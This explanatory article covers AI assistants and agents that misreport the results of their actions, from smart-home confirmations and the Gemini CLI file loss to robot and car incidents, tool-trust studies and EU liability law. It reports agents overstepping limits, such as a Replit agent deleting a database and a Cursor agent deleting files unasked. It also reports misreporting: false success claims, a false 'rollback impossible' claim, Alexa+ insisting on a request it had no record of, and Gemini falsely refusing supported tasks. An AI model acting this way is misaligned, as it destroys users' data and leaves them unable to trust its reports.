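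A post on Google's developer forum, *Intermittent "Function call doesn't exist" error with Google Workspace Extension (April 2026)* (2026), suggests how this could happen. A user describes calendar lookups that failed with the error in the title, even after the same function had worked earlier in the conversation. That user saw the error, but if a model received it while creating an event and confirmed the event anyway, the result would be an empty calendar like the one in the PhoneArena piece. There is no evidence that the two cases have the same cause.

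An early "OK" can also be followed by the wrong action. The *New York Times* reviewer asked Alexa+ to fade the bedroom light over the next hour until it went out. The assistant replied "OK" and switched the light off at once. Amazon confirmed that it was working on a bug with dimming bulbs. A check an hour later would have found the light off, as requested, so checking only the final state isn't enough when a command specifies how the change should happen.

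In January 2026, a user's light came on unprompted, according to a Reddit post described in Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user*. When the user asked why, Alexa+ replied that the user had requested it, gave the time as 8:38 PM, and repeated the claim after admitting that its routine logs contained no such command.

Android Authority concludes that the assistant hallucinated the command. That may be right, but the light and the explanation could have separate causes. For example, a voice on the television might have set off the microphone. The assistant's two statements are also compatible, because a log of routines wouldn't necessarily include a single spoken command. If the conversation history contained a misheard request, the assistant described its records correctly and the error happened in speech recognition. If the history contained nothing, the model made up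 both the request and the time. A transcript of the model's later answers can't settle which happened, but a saved recording from 8:38 PM would help.

One remedy is to let ordinary software write the confirmation from the device's reply, so that the model has no chance to embellish it. The wording then depends on what has come back:

| What the assistant has received | A reply it can justify |
|---|---|
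| The light reports that it is off | "The kitchen light is off." |
| The cloud service has accepted the command | "I've sent the command to the kitchen light." |
| Nothing before the timeout | "The kitchen light hasn't confirmed, so please check it." |
| A message that the hub can't reach the light | "I can't reach the kitchen light." |

The same approach works for questions about the past. If a user asks why a light came on, the assistant could return the log entry with its time and source (a voice command, a routine, or a tap in the app), or say that there is no entry.

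Such replies don't have to be long. In March 2026, Google shortened Gemini's confirmations, so a new alarm now gets "Alarm set for 9 AM" instead of a full sentence (Google, 2026). Software could fill in that phrase from the alarm stored in the Clock app. Sounds can also help. Android Authority reported in August that Gemini for Home now plays a descending tone when it turns a device off or down. This would alert a user whose request for "on" had been misinterpreted as "off". But if the tone plays when Gemini sends the command rather than when the device replies, it confirms only what Gemini tried to do.

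Accurate reporting conflicts with speed, which Google has worked on all year. An April update made commands to lights and plugs up to 1.5 seconds faster. An easy way to make an assistant feel faster is to confirm a command before the device has answered, but this would also produce more false successes. Users would notice these only if they checked the device, whereas they notice every slow reply. Nothing in Google's notes indicates that its assistant confirms commands early.

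### Several actions in one sentence

Confirmations are harder to get right when one request contains several actions. In its notes from May, Google suggests using a single sentence to ask Gemini to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a 20-minute timer and start a podcast. If each of the four commands has an independent 2% chance of failing, all four succeed 92% of the time (0.98⁴). In most of the other cases, three of the four succeed, so neither "Done" nor "Action failed" is correct.

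SafeHome, a program for home hubs, dealt with half-completed routines in 2021, before language models ran smart homes. In one example, a cooling routine closes a window and turns on the air conditioner. If the window fails to close but the air conditioner still starts, the household wastes electricity. With SafeHome, either all of a routine's essential commands take effect or the program returns the devices to their earlier state. The owner can mark other commands as optional, and a routine can finish without them.

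This works well for the window and the air conditioner, but less well for the four actions in Google's example. Few people would want the blinds to go back up because the podcast didn't start. They would want to know which action failed, so a reply that names it is better than an automatic reversal. Some actions, such as sounding an alarm, also can't be reversed, and the messages that restore the earlier state can get lost like any others.

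### What false reports cost users

Most of the evidence on these faults comes from user reports, which can't be used to calculate a failure rate because people rarely post about alarms that worked. Dozens of complaints on Reddit could come from a large or a tiny share of the watch owners who use Gemini at home.

The reports also don't establish that language models caused these failures. In August 2026, Google devices ignored some spoken requests for alarms for several days, until Google announced that it had "resolved the issue". Android Authority's *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm* (2026) notes that this affected the older Google Assistant as well as Gemini, which suggests that the fault was in a shared service. In September, Google confirmed that some speakers no longer controlled lights with Swedish names. *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home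 bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that the user who reported the fault was still using the old assistant. In 2024, before Gemini took over, Google Assistant deleted saved alarms when users asked it only to turn them off, a fault that Google acknowledged to Android Authority (2024).

Missed alarms are the clearest harm. In March 2025, a Pixel 9 owner's weekday work alarm failed to go off after years of working reliably, according to Android Central's *Some Pixel owners had a delayed start, thanks to alarm clock failures*. Dozens of others reported alarms that failed, rang late or turned off on their own. Some suspected that Gemini turned off every alarm when they asked it to cancel one. 9to5Google (2025) advised caution because users can make many kinds of mistakes with alarms and the symptoms varied.

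PhoneArena's opinion piece mentions medication reminders as another task where reliability is essential. It doesn't report a case of harm, but either kind of false report could cause one. If the assistant says it set a reminder when it didn't, the person may miss a dose. If it says it failed when it actually set the reminder, the person may set a second one, and someone who depends on reminders because of a poor memory might take a dose for each.

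According to the piece, a timer that works after an error message is arguably worse than one that doesn't work at all, because the user no longer knows what to trust. For a single timer this seems wrong. A false report of success can lead to a burnt dinner, which is worse than spending a few seconds checking the Clock app after a false error message. The argument is stronger over many timers. Someone who has found the timer running after ten error messages will probably stop checking, and may then miss a real failure.

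False refusals also teach users to repeat requests. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Gemini told a user it couldn't play white noise on a speaker and could only broadcast messages, then played it after some encouragement. The model was wrong about its own abilities, and no timeout was involved. In its May notes, Google mentions fewer cases in which Gemini "mistakenly claims it cannot perform a supported task", so this wasn't an isolated incident. Users who learn that a second request often works will also repeat themselves after a timeout, even when the first request has already gone through.

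Figures on trust are weak because they come from readers who chose to vote in a poll attached to Horne's article about a Gemini fault. Of the 598 votes, 29% described Gemini in Android Auto, Google's system for cars, as too chatty and unreliable, and 18% were from people who had gone back to Google Assistant. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some users were warming to Gemini by late November, particularly because it had become faster. Their warmer opinion doesn't show that Gemini's confirmations have become more accurate.

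Calculating a real failure rate would require counting every command and checking what each device did. Google has part of this information. In April it introduced Home Vitals, a web page where device makers can monitor their products' connection errors. It should help them find lost messages and slow replies. It would probably miss the watch fault if Gemini never sent a command, because there would be no connection error to record.

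## A failed command that led Gemini CLI to destroy files

A false report does more damage when an agent relies on it for its next action. In July 2025, a product manager called Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and summarises Gupta's account, in which a command to create a folder failed, the agent continued as if the folder existed, and its next commands overwrote all but one of his files. The files did disappear from their folder, but whether the agent overwrote them is less certain.

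### From one command to an empty folder

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move everything in it to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, and treated it as successful. Its next command appears in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces:

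```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder but not its subfolders, which the agent tried to move separately. The two dots stand for the folder one level up, so the new folder should have appeared next to the old one.

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes the next steps from the transcript. The agent listed the original folder, found no files in it, and declared this stage of the work complete. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the change. The agent tried to recover the files from a folder that didn't exist, failed, and apologised.

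### How moving a file can overwrite another

The Windows `move` command renames a file when the target is not an existing folder, as tldr's *move* explains. If a folder called "project" exists, `move a.txt project` puts the file inside it. If nothing has that name, the same command renames a.txt to "project", even if the user meant a folder. Moving a second file to that name replaces the first if the user confirms or if the command runs from a batch script (a file of saved commands), according to essential-books' *move*.

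Suppose that an agent moves three files, one at a time and without confirmation, to a folder that doesn't exist:

| Command | Left in the old folder | Text in the file "project" | Text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | a.txt, b.txt, c.txt | No such file | None |
| `move a.txt ..\project` | b.txt, c.txt | That of a.txt | None |
| `move b.txt ..\project` | c.txt | That of b.txt | a.txt |
| `move c.txt ..\project` | Nothing | That of c.txt | a.txt and b.txt |

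Each command technically succeeds, so none of them produces an error. If the target path had ended with a backslash (`..\project\`), Windows would have treated it as a folder and, because that folder was missing, returned the error "The system cannot find the path specified."

### What remains in doubt

Gupta gives this mechanism for the loss, but he wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows commands work and that AI had helped him analyse the incident. Several people in the thread on frontpage dispute the result. One points out that a `move` with an asterisk stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" instead of overwriting the same file repeatedly. Another claims that Windows creates the missing folder in this case. A third notes that overwriting would have left one file with the new folder's name on the desktop, and that the log's listing shows no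 such file.

The objection about the asterisk wouldn't apply if the agent had moved each file with a separate command, as Vanlightly describes. Another difficulty is that, according to Microsoft's documentation, `move` asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script. The documentation doesn't discuss commands that another program passes to Windows, as Gemini CLI did. kaluchi (2026), in *fix(core): prefer pwsh.exe over Windows PowerShell 5.1*, notes that the agent sent its commands through cmd.exe, an older Windows program, until October 2025.

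A simpler explanation is that `mkdir` succeeded but created the folder in the wrong place, and Gemini then moved the files there. The old folder would then be empty, with no error and no leftover file. People make this mistake too. In *Directory Missing!!!* (2024), a Windows user moves a folder to "\Sanjay", sees the message "1 dir(s) moved", and can't find it in the desktop folder called Sanjay. The leading backslash probably sent it to the top level of the drive. Nobody has shown that this happened to Gupta's files, but if it did, they may have remained intact.

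The cause of the supposed `mkdir` failure was never established either. The agent may have omitted the quotation marks around the folder's name, which contains a space, so that Windows read it as two names. One commenter suggests that the software around the model may have blocked the command because it reached outside the project folder. The command may also have failed with an error that never reached the model; another commenter reports seeing coding agents that received no indication of whether a terminal command had failed. The first mistake was clearly the model's only if it received an error and ignored it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool library ToolUniverse, attributes silent failures in general to the whole chain from the agent to the tool, so the tool alone is not always to blame.

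The agent's apology doesn't settle any of this. It stated that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. The explanation about `mkdir` was a guess, and an unknown location contradicts Gupta's theory that the files had overwritten each other. The agent also said it couldn't search outside the project folder, where misplaced files would have been, so its failure to find the data didn't justify its conclusion that the data was lost.

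A model asked what went wrong can reread the commands and their results, so its answer may contain useful clues. But it has no separate memory of why it chose a command or what happened on the disk. Gemini called its work "gross incompetence", but the dramatic tone isn't evidence of what went wrong either. Another user in the thread quotes similar apologies, including "I am beyond embarrassed", from a coding session with no reported loss of files.

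Believing such statements can be dangerous. In the same month, a Replit agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, and told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

### The check that was missing

Everything the agent did after `mkdir` depended on one belief, that the new folder existed where it was supposed to be. A single check before the first move would have tested it:

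```
mkdir "..\project"
dir ".."              (is "project" listed as a folder?)
   yes: move the files
   no:  stop and report the problem
```

This check would have stopped the chain whether `mkdir` had failed or had put the folder somewhere else. Listing the parent folder is safer than testing whether the new path exists, because an incorrect path could lead both `mkdir` and the test to the same wrong place. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta also identified the lack of such a check as the central fault.

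After the moves, the agent checked the source folder instead of the destination. The source folder would have been empty whether the move had succeeded, overwritten the files, or misplaced them. Listing the destination would have distinguished these outcomes, but too late to prevent any overwriting, unless the agent had moved one file first and looked for it before moving the rest.

Checking that a folder exists doesn't stop a command from deleting more than intended. Two users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describe such cases. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the agent tried to delete one temporary folder, but misplaced quotation marks and backslashes extended the command to the whole drive, and Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions in around 40 seconds. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent had finished moving some files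 and decided, without being asked, to delete the empty source folder, but a similar quoting error removed about 200 GB. The intended folder existed in both cases. A safer design would pass the folder's name to a delete function that refuses to delete anything outside the project, so that quoting errors couldn't change the target.

### How often models notice a wrong result

A missing check would matter less if models reliably noticed wrong results. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do by giving five models a broken calculator. For 300 arithmetic problems, it returned answers with a changed digit, an extra or missing digit, or the wrong sign. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and invent a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% below their best results without a calculator.

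Warning the models that the tool could be wrong often helped. When they reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. But Command-R's accuracy without step-by-step reasoning fell from 16% to 14% with the warning.

Sun and colleagues also ran an embodied test with ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. The unreliable tool was an object detector, which labels objects in the robot's camera view for the planner. In their example, the detector labels a tomato as an apple, so every later step of a plan involving the tomato relies on the wrong label. They count an error as critical only if it worsens performance on the task, so mislabelling some unrelated bread in the same room would be harmless. According to the summary of both tests in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), the models often accepted wrong outputs that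 came without an error signal, and a short warning improved detection.

Kraishan's own study moves from single answers to longer tasks, such as managing files, booking travel and controlling a vehicle's functions. Six models completed 1,920 runs of 24 tasks. In most runs, the software introduced one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument, or a correctly formatted result with plausible but wrong content. The first three faults produce an explicit error message. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an error message and 58.8% of those with wrong content.

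The second figure looks better than it is, because the models also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. If they raised such false alarms equally often in the faulty runs, the share of faults they really noticed can be estimated:

```
wrong value:     (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 44%
error message:   (0.913 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 88%
```

So the models recognised wrong values less than half the time. Instructing them to check each result made no measurable difference, unlike the warning in the calculator test. One likely reason is that a model can redo a multiplication on its own, but to check an account balance or the contents of a folder it usually needs a second observation, which the instruction doesn't provide.

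Models that reasoned before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than related models that didn't, but changed their plan 10.4 points more often, and their rate of recovery was unchanged as a result. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Qwen3, all well behind today's best, so the percentages may no longer hold.

Making models more capable may not be enough to solve the problem. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a specialised program that classifies items by their links to each other. Stronger language models adopted the program's answers more completely, even when they had better alternatives. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from web search, a code executor and another language model. On average, the models adopted more than a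 third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. Some questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, before adopting the wrong one. The robot planners that noted a missing washing machine and planned to use it anyway behaved similarly.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to the moment when an agent first accepts faulty data, before it has retried anything or drifted from its goal. Agents invented fewer answers when a second model checked the tools' structured outputs and sent corrections. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading results can leave an agent worse off than no results.

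Ordinary software can do some of the checking, but its success depends on the kind of error. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested automatic rules on faults modelled on real production incidents. The rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. A missing folder is the first kind of error, which is one reason Gupta's case seems so avoidable. The study also found that agents often completed their task even after a wrong value had spread to later steps, so tests that score only completion miss some of the damage.

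### When false feedback helped a robot

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found a case where accurate feedback didn't help an agent. They used a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that each have two positions. Some parts block others, and the agent has to discover which by trying to move them. The goal is to move one particular part within 20 attempts.

OpenAI's o1 first solved the puzzle with a real robot arm. It received colour images in some trials, images with depth information in others, and a text list of every part's exact position in the rest. It succeeded in 80% of trials in all three conditions, but it needed 11 steps with colour images and 15 with the list. With the images, it was wrong about whether a part had moved in 21.7% of steps, compared with 4.9% with the list. Zenkri and Brock therefore suspected that the errors were helping.

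To test this, they gave GPT-4o a simulated Lockbox and randomly reversed the reported results of its actions. If a part had moved, the model might be told that it hadn't, but the puzzle stayed the same. They tried error rates from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials at each. The model succeeded in 23.3% of trials with accurate reports and in roughly two-thirds with 40% of reports reversed, about 2.85 times as often. At higher error rates, its success rate fell again.

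The false reports probably helped by breaking up loops rather than by improving the model's reasoning, since a report that is wrong 40% of the time is barely more informative than a coin toss. When the model tried a blocked part, nothing changed, so its next input looked almost the same and it tended to repeat the same series of actions. A false report changed the input and led it to try something else. Loops were less common at the 40% error rate, and success was higher where loops were rarer (a correlation of −0.69).

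Zenkri and Brock caution that the simulation used a different model from the robot trials, so it shows a plausible mechanism but doesn't directly explain the robot's results. They tested only older OpenAI models and one puzzle layout. Given accurate information, a simple program inspired by human problem-solving beat o1 and solved the puzzle every time, so the accurate list contained enough information to solve it. Software that detects repeated actions and requires a different one would be a more sensible remedy than false feedback.

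Mistakes in the Lockbox also do little harm. A wrong belief wastes an attempt, and the agent can usually move the part back. Gupta's agent lost track of a folder full of files because of one wrong belief. Whether an error is useful exploration or a disaster depends largely on whether someone can reverse it.

### Undoing the damage

A deleted file can't be restored without a copy, so recovery has to be prepared before anything goes wrong. Vanlightly lists several methods from databases and file systems. A journal records each operation before it runs. Versioned storage keeps the old contents when data changes. An append-only log records corrections without erasing earlier entries, and a read-only backup keeps a copy that the agent can't alter.

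In the three-file example, a record of actions isn't enough to recover every file. The journal would contain three moves to "project". Reversing the last one restores c.txt, but then "project" no longer exists, so the other two moves can't be reversed. The journal shows exactly how a.txt and b.txt disappeared, but only a backup or an older version contains their text. A safer way to move files is to copy them, compare the copies with the originals, and delete the originals only if they match.

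Backups also need to be somewhere the agent can't delete them. Many programmers use Git, which stores earlier versions of a project, but it normally keeps them in a hidden folder inside the project, where an agent can delete them along with everything else. A copy on a machine the agent can't access avoids this. According to an anonymous commenter in *Another AI fail*, Gemini CLI already had a way to revert changes, but users had to switch it on.

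The agent that caused the damage is a poor choice to repair it, as Vanlightly argues, because the false belief behind the first error also distorts the repair. Gupta's agent looked for the files in a folder that may never have existed. Any further commands could have overwritten deleted data that recovery software might still have found. After such a failure, it is better to stop the agent, save the log, and let a person or separate software attempt the repair based on the actual state of the disk.

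Some actions can't be undone even with perfect records. Vanlightly's example is an email that the wrong person has already read. People can easily overlook this with physical actions because most devices have an opposite command, which restores the device's state but not necessarily the world's.

| Action | What the opposite command does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a room | Turns the heater off | The heat, until it dissipates; the energy used; harm to a pet or a person |
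| Heating food | Turns the oven off | Cooked or burnt food, or a fire |
| Spilling water | None; a robot can only wipe it up | A ruined laptop or a damaged floor |
| Unlocking a door | Locks it again | Anyone who came in, and anything they took |

If the front door was unlocked at 14:02 and locked again at 14:10, an accurate log and devices restored to their earlier state would not undo the eight minutes in which the household was exposed. For these actions, recovery means limiting the harm, for example with a lock that closes again after 30 seconds or a heater with a maximum temperature that the agent can't change. Confirming the action before it runs is the stronger protection.

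## Reported physical incidents and who is liable

A hallucinated action can injure someone when the agent controls a robot or a car. Most humanoid incidents that made the news in 2026 probably had other causes, such as poor balance, a lost remote connection or a scripted movement. In the clearest case of a wrong command causing an accident, a car's voice assistant switched off the headlights on a highway at night.

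### Humanoid robots that fell or kicked

In August, a humanoid robot fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), the robot had reportedly lost its remote-control connection, and engineers struggled to switch it off. A Mint columnist adds that the engineers had to pin it down first. Neither account mentions an injury or gives a technical explanation.

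A lost connection explains why the operators couldn't control the robot, but not why it thrashed. One guess is that its balance software kept running and made corrections that only work when the robot is upright. That would be a control fault with no language model involved.

On 7 September, a humanoid robot in the Chinese city of Shaoxing kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes the man as a developer of the robot and says he dodged a second kick and was unhurt. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that the developers blamed faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor, but Khaama Press's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration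 in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that nobody had announced a cause. Another possible explanation is that the robot was running a prepared routine while the man stood too close, since it ended with something like a martial-arts bow.

In an incident reported in June, a robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public show in Xinjiang, probably while performing a prepared routine. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) describes a robot in a blue wig, apparently a Unitree G1, performing a roundhouse kick. According to local press, the child was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, the software made no error. The missing safeguard was a requirement that nobody be within reach of the robot's leg before it kicked.

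Another widely shared video, from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, may not show a malfunction. In early September, a customer pushed the shop's robot, Syoma, which then kicked and punched at people until staff stopped it. The shop confirmed the incident on Instagram and said everyone was fine. But Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* points out that the shop often uses Syoma in comic advertising, including a series in which the robot goes on a date. The video could show a fault, a programmed reaction to a push, remote control or a staged advert.

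An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), records that a malfunctioning humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, China. In October, a Unitree H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip in Hangzhou, one day after the company unveiled it. Unitree had not commented when Global Times published *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

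The table compares these cases with the five kinds of error (missing target, wrong device or argument, unrequested action, command without effect, and false report).

| Incident | Harm | Likely cause | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, fall | None reported | Lost connection, then a control fault | Unrequested action, if the thrashing counts as an action |
| Shaoxing, kick | None | Sensor or control fault, or a scripted kick | Unrequested action, unless the kick was scripted |
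| Xinjiang, kick | A child, not seriously hurt | Scripted kick with the child in reach | None, if the robot followed its script |
| Saratov, fight | None | Unknown, perhaps staged | Unrequested action, if it was genuine |
| Chengdu, collision | A spectator injured | Unspecified malfunction | Unclear |
| Hangzhou, flip | The robot's leg | Loss of balance | Command without its intended effect |

None of the reports shows that a language model chose the harmful movement. The reports rely heavily on short videos, which can show that a robot kicked but not what command it received.

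### Why a walking robot is hard to stop

The emergency stop on a circular saw can simply cut the power, but a two-legged robot falls without power because it relies on its motors to constantly correct its balance.

The fall itself can be dangerous. A rough estimate treats the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of height *L* that tips over from its feet. The energy that it loses in height becomes energy of rotation, which gives the speed *v* of its head when it hits the floor (*m* is its mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity):

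```
m × g × L/2 = ½ × (m × L²/3) × (v/L)²
v = √(3 × g × L)
  = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s, or 25 km/h
```

A robot whose knees fold would land more slowly than this 1.7-metre rod. But the Mint columnist imagines home robots of about 70 kg, and a robot that heavy could badly injure a child even at half the rod's speed.

The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting a machine's power immediately, cutting it after a controlled halt, and leaving it on after a controlled halt. An upright humanoid usually needs a controlled halt before the power is cut. It should stop its arms, put both feet down and lower itself until it can't fall any further. If it is already on its back, as in Beijing, cutting the power immediately is safer.

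A controlled halt depends on the balance software, which may be the part that failed. A separate circuit can therefore cut the power if the robot hasn't reached a stable position within a set time, such as two seconds. The robot may then fall, so people still have to keep their distance.

The stop command also has to reach the robot. If the remote sends a signal several times a second, the robot can begin a controlled halt by itself when the signals stop, which would cover a lost connection like the one in Beijing. A second person should have a stop button too, because the robot in Shaoxing kicked away the device its operator was using to control it. Stop buttons should also be easy to reach. Charter97's *Видеохит* (2026) reports that the Saratov robot stopped only when an employee got behind it and pressed the power button on its back.

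The Mint columnist argues for a hardware switch that cuts power to the robot's movement without relying on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's response to commands. This would have helped in Beijing, but if the robot is standing, the switch should start the controlled halt before cutting power. Keeping spectators out of reach would have protected the child in Xinjiang, but no switch would have, because a kick is over before anyone can react.

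In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, including how to handle falls and hardware failures, while fewer dealt with standards or software security.

### The car that switched off its headlights

On 25 February 2026, a driver in China asked a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, to turn off its reading lights. The car switched off its headlights instead and then hit a guardrail (Caixin, *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate*, 2026). This case is much better documented than the robot incidents. A dashcam recorded the crash, and Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co sales executive, confirmed what had happened (Ismail, *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*,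 2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reports no known injuries.

According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the system apparently interpreted the request as covering all of the car's lights. The driver asked it to turn the headlights back on, and it replied that the "operation could not be completed". The car then crashed. Its speed isn't known, but at 100 km/h a car would travel about 140 metres in the dark during a five-second exchange with a voice assistant.

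If the car switched off the headlights instead of the reading lights, as Caixin describes, it chose the wrong device. If it switched off both, as Internet Info Agency reports, switching off the headlights was an unrequested action, like switching off a fan along with the kitchen light. The attempt to restore the headlights was a command without effect. The assistant correctly reported that failure, but the driver still had no headlights.

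Nobody has published the technical cause. Speech recognition may have missed the word "reading", or the software that interprets requests may have matched the right words to the wrong group of lights. In Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), Zhang Xiang, who heads an industry association, described a problem of voice recognition and control logic. His description fits either explanation and doesn't establish whether a language model was involved.

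Tests of other cars suggest the problem wasn't limited to one brand. A second report from Internet Info Agency (2026) found that Zeekr cars and the Deepal S05 also obeyed "turn off all lights". Tesla's assistant told drivers to park first, and Xiaomi's cars had to be in Park. Ismail reports that when owners tried this, explicit requests to turn off the headlights were mostly blocked, but vaguer requests to turn off all the lights worked in some models.

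Those models apparently checked the wording of the request when they should have checked its effect. A similar rule in the Z20 might explain both of its errors. If the car blocked voice commands that named the headlights, it would have rejected "turn on the headlights" but allowed a broader command that switched them off. This is speculation, but it shows why a safety rule has to distinguish turning headlights on, which is almost always safe on a dark road, from turning them off, which almost never is.

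Lynk & Co apologised the next day and sent out a software update. While the car is moving, the driver can now turn off the headlights only by hand. The fix works whatever caused the error, because the headlights stay on even if the assistant misinterprets the request again. But it doesn't make the assistant interpret requests more accurately, so other functions that matter for safety need their own limits.

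According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's site, the company did not formally recall the cars, although some experts wanted it to. The summary also links the crash to a Chinese proposal to require physical buttons for key functions, but the crash can't have prompted the proposal, which the summary dates to 12 February, almost two weeks earlier.

### How many mistakes a reliable robot makes

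A handful of videos gives no idea of how often robots make mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, use simple arithmetic to show why a high success rate may not be enough. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day:

```
10,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 100
```

Over a 16-hour day, that is one mistake about every ten minutes. The same calculation gives these results for more reliable robots:

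| Movements that go as intended | Mistakes per robot |
|---|---|
| 99% | 100 a day |
| 99.9% | 10 a day |
| 99.99% | 1 a day |
| 99.9999% | 1 every 100 days |

Even one mistake per million movements adds up across many robots. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that companies will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026. If each made 10,000 movements a day at that error rate, together they would make about 820 mistakes a day.

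Most of these mistakes would be harmless, such as a dropped sock. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one mistake in 1,000 injures someone. The 99% reliable robot would then injure someone every ten days on average, and the 99.99% reliable robot about once every three years. How often a mistake causes harm therefore matters as much as how often the robot makes one. A household can reduce the harm by keeping the robot away from the stove or the baby.

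Very low error rates are also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a robot makes fewer than one mistake per million movements, a tester needs about three million movements in a row without a mistake. One robot making 10,000 movements a day would take 300 days to do this, and a software update in that time could invalidate the result.

The calculation also leaves out accidents that happen when a robot works as intended. If the engineers in Xinjiang were right that their robot did, the kick that hit the child counts as a correct movement.

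### What changes in EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to claim compensation for accidents involving software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A robot bought in November 2026 will therefore still fall under the old rules if it injures a visitor in 2028.

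The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. An injured person can claim from the robot's manufacturer and from the company that made a defective component, such as the AI model. If both are liable, the person can claim the full amount from either. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by the lack of a necessary safety update, while it controls the product's software.

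A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, how it interacts with connected products, and whether it can keep learning after sale. This standard makes it hard to accept Zhang's view that the headlight fault was a stage in the development of smart cars and not a failure of product quality. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. That would be difficult for Lynk & Co, because two competitors were already blocking the same command when people tested them within days of the crash.

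Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can challenge these presumptions.

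These rules matter because even experts struggle to find the step where an agent went wrong. Someone injured by a thrashing robot could point to the obvious malfunction without proving whether it began in a sensor, the balance software or an AI model.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. The Saratov customer's brief fright wouldn't qualify. The directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data, unless the person used the data for professional purposes, so Anuraag Gupta's lost files might qualify if they were private but not if they were for work. If a free backup exists, there may be no loss to compensate.

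A crash like the headlight one could happen in Europe, where Lynk & Co sells the Z20 as the 02. But the directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, so a driver who escaped unhurt could not use it to claim for the wrecked car. The driver would have to rely on insurance, the sales contract or other national law. The directive wouldn't cover damage to the guardrail either, because only natural persons can claim under it.

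### Safety rules before the sale

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) governs what manufacturers must do before they sell a machine. According to its corrected text, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It requires an emergency stop to end a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. That probably rules out an emergency stop that makes a walking robot collapse onto someone nearby.

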